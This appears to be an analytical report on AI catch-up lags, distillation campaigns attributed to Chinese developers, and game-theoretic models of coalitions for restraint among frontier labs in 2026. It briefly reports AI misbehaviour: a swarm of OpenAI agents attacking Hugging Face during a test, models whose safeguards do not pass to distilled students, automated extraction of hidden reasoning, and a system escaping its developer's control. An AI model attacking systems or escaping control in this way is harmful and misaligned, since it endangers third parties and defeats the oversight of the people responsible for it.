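Training costs halve about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with training compute, so a developer with much less compute can still do nearly as well as the leader. For example, if doubling performance takes 1,000 times as much compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute achieves 79 percent of the leader's performance.

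Goldstein and Salib's main example of falling training costs is DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That is a 20-fold fall in about 21 months, or roughly 5.5-fold a year. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research needed to discover such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

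Falling costs alone do not support the claim that catching up takes only six months. Even at the fastest rate in the table, a capability that first cost $500 million still costs $65 million six months later. If costs halve every eight months, the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, it costs almost $300 million. A follower that is only six months behind must therefore have a large budget, learn directly from the leaders, or accept a slightly weaker model. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. A 60-fold yearly gain would explain only a fourfold saving over four months.

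Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is more sceptical about whether laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete at the frontier. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. More efficient methods help followers catch up only if followers benefit more than the leaders do.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer laboratories will discover better methods faster than the leaders. These laboratories have talented researchers and a strong reason to economise, but developers use most of their computing power for experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that researchers have historically needed large amounts of computing power to develop and test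 the biggest algorithmic advances.

Copying the leaders' methods works better, but it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch thinks distillation helps followers more, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

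These two views are compatible, because Goldstein and Salib are discussing developers that stay slightly behind, while Epoch is asking whether they can reach a moving frontier. Goldstein and Salib's claim matters more if the leaders freeze development, since a follower then need only reach the level at which they stopped. Once a follower gets there, Epoch's argument matters more, because the follower would have nobody left to copy and would have to go further with less computing power. It might then slow down considerably.

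Goldstein and Salib welcome fast followers because they limit how long a leader can charge monopoly prices. The same speed is a problem for collective restraint, because the leaders have less time before someone else offers what they are holding back.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Automated research could widen the leaders' advantage in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Epoch points out that the leaders can run more copies of the best models to help with their own research. In April 2026 it judged the benefit perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

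Suppose a follower is four months behind, and automated research doubles the leader's pace while the follower's stays the same. After a year, the follower matches what the leader could do eight months earlier, so the lag has doubled. The capability gap has quadrupled, from four months of progress at the old pace to 16.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a more extreme case, in which AI systems improve the software that produces their successors, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. Whether this happens depends partly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress can accelerate when r is above 1, because each doubling of effort then produces more than enough extra AI labour for the next.

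Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers an explosion less likely than not, because much past progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs, so software alone might achieve much less.

A wider lead would give the leaders more time to pause before a follower caught up. But it would make cheating more tempting, because a developer that cheated might win permanently. An agreement that limited only public releases would leave the leaders free to continue their research internally.

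### How much time restraint buys

If the fastest developer outside an agreement makes open-weight models and keeps its current pace, restraint by the leaders creates a delay only as long as the catch-up lag, which is about four months for general capability and six or seven for cyber capability. The delay could be longer if the private tests are right, or if the follower depends on learning from the leaders. It would be shorter if a closed rival were closer behind.

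A developer whose model is good at finding security flaws could use even a few months to help software companies fix them before similar models spread. But Pilz and colleagues note that this kind of defence works best when the defender's model is much stronger than the attacker's. If the leaders stop improving their models while others continue, they gradually lose that advantage.

Pilz and colleagues also think a joint pause by frontier developers is likely to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability. During a long pause, the access effect gives more developers that capability, and stopping them may require global coordination and strict oversight of computing power.

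A permanent rule against a fixed dangerous capability faces the same problem. Suppose the capability costs $500 million today and only four developers can spend that much, but 12 can spend $83 million and 50 can spend $14 million. If the cost falls sixfold a year, the rule must cover four developers now, 12 after one year and 50 after two. These developer counts are invented, but the access effect implies that the number will rise unless developers leave the industry or lose their funding.

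Enforcement also has to cover cheaper computing clusters over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.3 times as cheap, the cost of the hardware needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. After three years, an inspector would have to find clusters that cost about a sixtieth as much as the first ones. A fixed compute threshold would not solve this, because models could reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency alone rose sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 15 months, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover every model that had it.

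## Distillation and other ways followers learn from leaders

Followers stay within months of the leaders partly because costs fall and partly because they learn from the leaders. The most controversial way they learn is distillation, which American companies and government agencies repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing on a huge scale during 2026. The more followers gain by learning from the leaders, the more they would slow down if the leaders stopped.

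### How a model learns from a stronger one

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible answer. Today a developer usually collects text from a stronger model and trains its own model to predict that text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this.

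*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses for the stronger model. It can write new training examples, set out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing data, and grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. Grading is most valuable when success is hard to judge. For example, it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software has been converted into another programming language without breaking it. The weaker model is unlikely to become much better than the stronger one by imitation alone, but it might if it practises against a good grader.

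The method does not need enormous amounts of text. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune its reasoning model, R1. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese firms in February 2026 contained an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of that would be 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, a large difference but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS claims.

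Distillation seems to work best for skills whose results a developer can check, such as programming. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that Chinese developers appear to have borrowed most, and come closest to the frontier, in multi-step coding tasks. They are further behind on abstract puzzles. But CNAS points out that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had simply focused on commercially useful skills.

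Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that safeguards do not pass to the student at all. In its experiments, the company found that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If this is right, leaders that agreed to release strong models only with strict safeguards would still be helping others build models without them.

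### Other routes from leader to follower

Distillation cannot copy a whole model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a thief who wants the entire model must take its weights, the numbers that training produces (Toner, 2026). A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes. Whoever has them gets all the model's abilities without the research team, the computing power or the months of work.

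Methods are easier to move because an important insight may fit in one sentence, and researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. Methods can also be stolen. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages. Training data can leak too. Shortly before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies data to leading American developers.

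Much of this learning is legal. Epoch AI mentions that followers pick up gossip among researchers and rebuild new methods from public information. It also suggests that a breakthrough encourages others to put more effort into the same problem, because they now know it can be solved.

Followers can also save money by waiting. Developers buy virtual environments in which their models practise tasks, and they pay a premium for the newest ones. ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer the same environments to more buyers a few months later, at far lower prices. It calls all these advantages "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another.

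The routes differ in how much they would still offer if the leaders stopped improving their models.

| Route | What the follower gets | If the leaders stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Examples, reasoning and grading from the leaders' current models | It could approach those models but would have no better ones to copy |
| Stolen weights | One complete model | It would have that model but no successor to steal |
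| Hiring, leaks and published research | Methods | It could keep applying them with its own computing power |
| Buying training environments later | The leaders' practice tasks at a lower price | Existing tasks would get cheaper, but developers would probably order fewer new ones |

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations, and it is an interested party. The accused firms compete with it, often by giving away their models. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead against such rivals. It wanted the government to act because existing export controls do not cover large-scale distillation. Anthropic identifies the firms from account data and network records that outsiders cannot easily check.

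On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

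In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a distillation campaign against Claude, in a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, put the number of fake accounts at 25,000. In September, Anthropic published much larger figures for Alibaba and new ones for Moonshot and DeepSeek. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February: these three, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

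| Disclosure | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Before 23 February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | April to June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
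| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No total given |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The second is much larger, perhaps because the traffic grew or because Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek collected exchanges with Claude for training, and also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. It also alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help with AI research.

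The accused firms have said little in reply. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common industry technique. Tian is not neutral, since Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. But Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate, and objects to its use in secret and without permission.

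American developers have copied from each other too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

The US government has taken the companies' side. In April a White House memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, based mainly in China, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these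 firms' AI development.

The agencies base that conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The campaigns show that the firms badly wanted the data, but not that the data produced most of their progress. Some of the agencies' dates also cannot be right. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Most of the other listed models came out after the first version of R1.

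The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If they are right, Goldstein and Salib's claim that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million is true only for a developer that can get similar data cheaply.

### How much distillation explains

Toner told the senators that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies had used distillation, but that public information did not show how much it had helped them. She thought it was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so closely, and considered several other factors at least as important.

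A direct test of how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the Chinese firms' models nor their data. CNAS infers a large benefit from the firms' behaviour, arguing that investing so much in a technique that did not work would be a remarkable mistake. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* adds that Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 describe a deliberate effort to distil the leaders' reasoning. The investment and the papers are good evidence that distillation helps, but firms would also distil for a modest gain if it cost little.

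The best-known attempt to put a number on the gain comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. ChinaTalk describes the estimate, which has three steps:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
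3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this partly on DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's outputs.

That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, according to Epoch AI. The match is encouraging, but it holds only if hiring, leaks and original Chinese research did not also narrow the gap.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the first two steps. Suppose leaders and followers use equally good methods, and that their effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows G-fold a year. A developer with R times less computing power then trails by

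12 × ln(R)/ln(G) months.

The previous section gave fivefold yearly growth in training compute and estimates of threefold or sixfold yearly gains from better methods. Multiplying these gives a G of 15 or 30. For R, the table uses IFP's 16 and a lower figure of 5.3. The lower figure is the ratio of the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity (74 percent) to China's (14 percent), according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security.

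| Computing advantage (R) | Yearly gain from better methods | Expected lead | Left to explain, if the actual lead is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3-fold | 12.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 16 | 6-fold | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 5.3 | 3-fold | 7.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 5.3 | 6-fold | 5.9 months | Nothing |

The first row nearly reproduces IFP's result, while in the last row the Chinese laboratories are slightly further behind than their computing power would predict. The lower ratio can't simply replace IFP's, because it compares whole countries rather than leading laboratories and dates from October 2025. But 16 may overstate the American advantage in computing power for training and research. American laboratories need much of their capacity to serve customers, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn only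 about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The third step relies on DeepSeek's experiments, which used small student models and a teacher model whose reasoning DeepSeek could see in full. A large model that already has most of the teacher's skills may gain less, especially if the owner hides the teacher's reasoning.

According to ChinaTalk, the total benefit of following is probably larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to follow. It also adds two months to the measured American lead, since American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. But a longer actual lead implies a smaller benefit from following. If computing power alone would produce a 13-month lead and the actual lead is about nine months, all kinds of following combined account for only four months. For ChinaTalk's larger figure to be right, the lead expected from computing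 power would have to be well over 13 months.

Chinese AI scientists do original research, which is one reason to doubt that distillation plays a large role. Toner calls them "genuinely innovative", and DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer chips. ChinaTalk agrees with Epoch AI that the leaders discover more and can copy what the followers discover. This is less convincing for methods that only a developer short of chips has much reason to perfect.

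ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, may be a counterexample. According to an unconfirmed report, it bans its teams from distilling other companies' models. Neither Anthropic's September list nor the agencies' advisory names ByteDance. If the company keeps up without distillation, others may not need it either. But CNAS mentions an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread in China.

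The amount of copying also corresponds poorly to the quality of the resulting models. Between May and July, Anthropic counted more than six times as many exchanges from Alibaba as from Moonshot. Yet Engadget describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, rather than any Alibaba model, as one of the most advanced from a Chinese company. This is weak evidence, because the counts cover only what one American company detected, and a model may learn more from a few well-chosen questions than from millions of careless ones. But it does suggest that how a developer uses the data matters a great deal.

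### What the countermeasures have achieved

Leading developers now hide most of their models' reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone. They also try to detect and block attempts to extract it.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the reasoning data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 percent while mistakenly blocking less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in the company's own tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0 percent of the time from GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards.

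Both companies were measuring their own defences, and Anthropic admits that it does not know how long its safeguards will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. If the same cut applied to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, a 90 percent reduction would leave the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three February campaigns together, compared with 1.5 million after a 99 percent reduction.

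Reducing extraction may not weaken followers, and neither company has shown that its measures slowed a rival. Customers still have to see final answers and finished code, and a follower can test the code to find which examples are worth learning from. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

Blocking distillation is also a collective action problem, because if one leader protects its model well, followers can learn from another's. Each developer sees only the traffic on its own service, and CNAS notes that cloud companies that resell access to the models promise their customers privacy. According to Security Management, the April memorandum included an offer to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. Cooperation should be easier here than on a pause, because each developer protects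 its own sales by joining. But blocking distillation also loses them revenue. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which a less careful rival could have served instead.

### Why a dependent follower slows when the leader slows

IFP's figures imply that a follower could match the leaders much sooner than it could pass them. If the leaders froze development but kept selling their current models, a follower 6.5 months behind could keep learning from those models and match them in perhaps 6.5 months. To go further, it would need its own computing power, which IFP estimates would let it pass the frozen level only after about 13 months. The freeze would therefore delay more advanced capabilities for about twice as long as the measured gap suggests. With the lowest expected lead in the table, 5.9 months, the follower's dependence on the leaders' models would add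 nothing to the delay.

The longer delay depends on the assumption that a student model cannot overtake its teachers by learning from them. A follower might overtake them by combining the strengths of several models, or by using them to grade its own model's attempts during training. It would also keep the methods it had already learned. A follower that depends on leaders would therefore slow down rather than stop.

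The effect also depends on what the leaders hold back. If they delayed only their public releases and continued research internally, followers would have no new models to distil. ChinaTalk expects that the leaders' real advantage would then hold steady or grow. Followers could still get some of that progress from stolen weights or departing researchers.

Distillation thus increases the number of developers near the frontier by more than it increases the number that could advance it alone. Anthropic's list adds seven laboratories to the count of close followers, but an agreement among the leaders would slow the followers that depend on the leaders' models, even if those followers didn't sign it. This would work only if every leader took part. If one stayed out and kept releasing better models, it would pull ahead of the other leaders, and every follower could distill its models.

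## Which developers must join for restraint to hold

Getting every developer near the frontier to sign an agreement may be impossible, so it matters how many are enough. The delay test described earlier identifies which developers must take part in a pause for it to last a given time, but not whether they would gain by taking part. A method from economics can show whether they would, and why the agreements that would do the most good often attract few members.

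### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling studied choices between two options in which each person's choice affects everyone else. Most hockey players then went without helmets, which gave each of them a small advantage, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Schelling asked how large a group, known as a critical coalition, must be for its members to do better by giving up such an advantage together than if nobody gave it up, even while everyone else keeps it.

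Suppose each developer that holds back bears a cost c and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit b, for example by making a disaster less likely. If k developers hold back, each of them gets kb − c. They do at least as well as they would with no restraint if

k ≥ c/b.

With a cost c of 5 and a benefit b of 2, c/b is 2.5, so at least three developers must join. Each of the three gains 6 − 5 = 1. A developer that held back alone would lose 3, and two together would lose 1 each. Outsiders do best, because they gain 6 from the three members' restraint without holding back themselves.

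Outsiders may also undo some of the members' restraint by hiring their staff, winning their customers and advancing faster as a result. If outsiders make up a share m of the lost progress, the condition becomes

k ≥ c/(b(1 − m)).

When m is one half, this gives 5/(2 × 0.5) = 5. Five members would only break even, so they would need a sixth to come out ahead. When m is three quarters, the break-even number is ten, about twice the number of developers that lead in capability.

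A single hold-out can therefore turn the other developers' gain from restraint into a loss. Suppose the industry has only five developers, and the fifth stays out and makes up half of the progress that the other four give up. Each of the four then loses 1. If the fifth joins, no one makes up that progress, and all five gain 5.

Nobody has measured c, b or m for AI, and m depends heavily on who stays out. A leader that stayed out could make up nearly all the lost progress. A follower that depends on the leaders' models would make up less. This is partly why ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that American developers could slow down and lose less of their lead than many people assume.

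### Why members leave and outsiders stay out

A group can be worth forming and still break up. *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) defines a cartel as stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies the same conditions to treaties between countries, which no higher authority can force to join.

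In an industry of ten developers, where the cost is 5, the benefit is 2 and none of the lost progress is made up, only a group of three meets both conditions. If one of the three left, the other two would lose by continuing to restrain themselves, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 1. A fourth developer would get 3 by joining but gets 6 as an outsider, so it stays out. If four had joined, any of them could leave, rely on the other three and get 6 instead of 3.

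The table repeats this calculation for other benefits, keeping the cost at 5.

| Benefit to each developer from one developer's restraint | Size of the stable group | Total gain from the stable group | Total gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 35 | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 150 |
| 4 | 2 | 70 | 350 |

When each developer's restraint does more good, fewer developers are enough to make an agreement worthwhile, so more can free ride. The stable group still achieves more in total, but a much smaller share of what is possible. Barrett found a similar pattern in more general models, where treaties could attract many signatories only when they improved little on having no treaty.

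A larger group can hold together if its members deal with each other repeatedly, because they may punish a firm that leaves. Developers can also write the agreement so that it takes effect only once a minimum number have signed. If all seven developers in a group must sign, each knows that refusing would block the agreement, so none can free ride. But this also gives each developer a veto. If each is 90 percent likely to sign and they decide independently, the chance that all sign is 73 percent for three developers and 48 percent for seven.

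Members may also get a benefit that outsiders do not. If that benefit is worth p to each member, a developer gains by joining whenever b + p is greater than c, whatever the others do. In the example, p must be above 3. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that such rewards are strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This is his account of his own company, and it may hold more for practices that are easy to adopt than for a long delay.

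The model also assumes that each developer's restraint is equally useful. If the danger comes mainly from the least restrained leader, there may be no benefit until every leader joins. Suppose each of five leaders loses 5 by holding back and gains 10 only if all five do so. A developer that left would end the benefit for itself too, so it would have no reason to free ride. It might still leave if it expected to win the race alone, or if it suspected that another member was about to leave. Such an agreement depends more on trust and good inspection than on penalties for free riders.

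### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, so they thought restraint would require more than one developer to join. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

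That month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Passing the review could later become a condition of selling in the United States. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, but not start-ups or academic systems. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Hassabis expected other developers to volunteer partly for the prestige of having their models count as frontier.

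Amodei went further on 12 September by asking developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Under his proposal, which he called pacing, developers would keep training models but slow gains in capability enough for safety work to keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

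His plan has three steps, and each needs more participants than the one before:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

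Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second requires its rivals to take part, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. He preferred regulation to a voluntary agreement because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But legislation is slow, so he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, as The Indian Express reported.

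The other leaders mostly agreed with the goal but committed to much less. Altman said the industry needed to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also supported the call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

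Musk's qualification matters because withholding new models from the public would delay misuse but would not stop a system from escaping its developer's control. Altman's promise on evaluators would help verify a slowdown but would not itself slow development.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a federal law covering risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and safety thresholds that a developer must meet before advancing further. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

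The speed limit is an example of a developer accepting more restraint when its rivals must accept it too. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the proposed law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days. So Amodei asked for a wait four to six times as long when it would bind every developer. This fits the model of a developer that loses more the longer it waits and whose benefit depends on what the others do.

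### How Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals

Anthropic's written policy explicitly ties its restraint to its competitors' progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. The earlier version promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the February 2026 revision, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

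A developer's lead depends on which rivals are still advancing. In the earlier example, five developers would reach a capability in months 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14. Suppose some of them wait for the same number of months, but none of them will wait so long that a developer outside the group overtakes it.

| Developers that wait | Longest wait before an outsider overtakes a member |
|---|---|
| The first | 2 months |
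| The first two | 3 months |
| The first three | 4 months |
| The first four | 5 months |

In a group of four, the leader could wait 14 months before falling behind the fifth developer, but the fourth developer could wait only five months. Adding members therefore lengthens the pause slowly, because the pause can last only as long as the smallest lead that any member has over the outsiders. The group could instead wait until a fixed date. If the first two developers both waited until month 5, the leader would wait five months and its rival three. That would delay the capability for longer, but the leader would lose its two-month head start.

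A promise to pause only when well ahead of every competitor can also prevent a pause that everyone wants. Suppose two developers are level and each has made this promise. Neither promise would take effect, even if both developers were willing to stop together. A promise to pause if the other pauses would avoid this problem.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. The blog called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. Requiring every rival to join prevents free riding, but it also lets any one of them block the pledge. A pledge that took effect once a few named leaders had joined would be easier to trigger.

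Anthropic has nevertheless held back without a promise from its rivals. In his second essay, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace of progress, six weeks corresponds to about 1.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it is nearly as long as a typical leading model stays in first place. But smaller experiments continued, so Anthropic probably lost less progress than this.

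The company also had private reasons to wait. Better security protects weights that a competitor might steal, so Anthropic could gain from the delay even if no rival followed. In that case, the delay is weak evidence of whether developers would make a sacrifice that mainly benefits others. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is better evidence. Amodei said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That fits the February policy, since a company with a lead of several months can give up some of it.

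Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date for pretraining and that it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. In its October share prospectus, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay probably took place.

Embedded evaluators could confirm such dates to rivals that want proof before they slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that written risk reports would constrain xAI or Meta if either chose to game them. A developer that signs an agreement but games its reports is in effect an outsider, so the coalition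 may be smaller than its list of members.

### Who belongs to the arrangements of 2026

By early December 2026 American developers had three joint arrangements in place or in preparation.

| Arrangement | Members | Notable absentees | What it asks of members | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from 2023; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | xAI; Chinese developers | Cooperation on safety research and practices | Running, with no legal power |
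| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning it | Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Chinese developers are not among the planners | Standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors | No confirmed launch |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | In force but not binding |

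Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing the Standards Authority before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They modeled it on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers, and first wanted federal oversight. They decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not decided how the body would enforce its standards.

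The accord became more specific on 3 December, when its six signatories met members of the government's AI task force. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to have its own team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models, and the companies are to announce a process for checking that their models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

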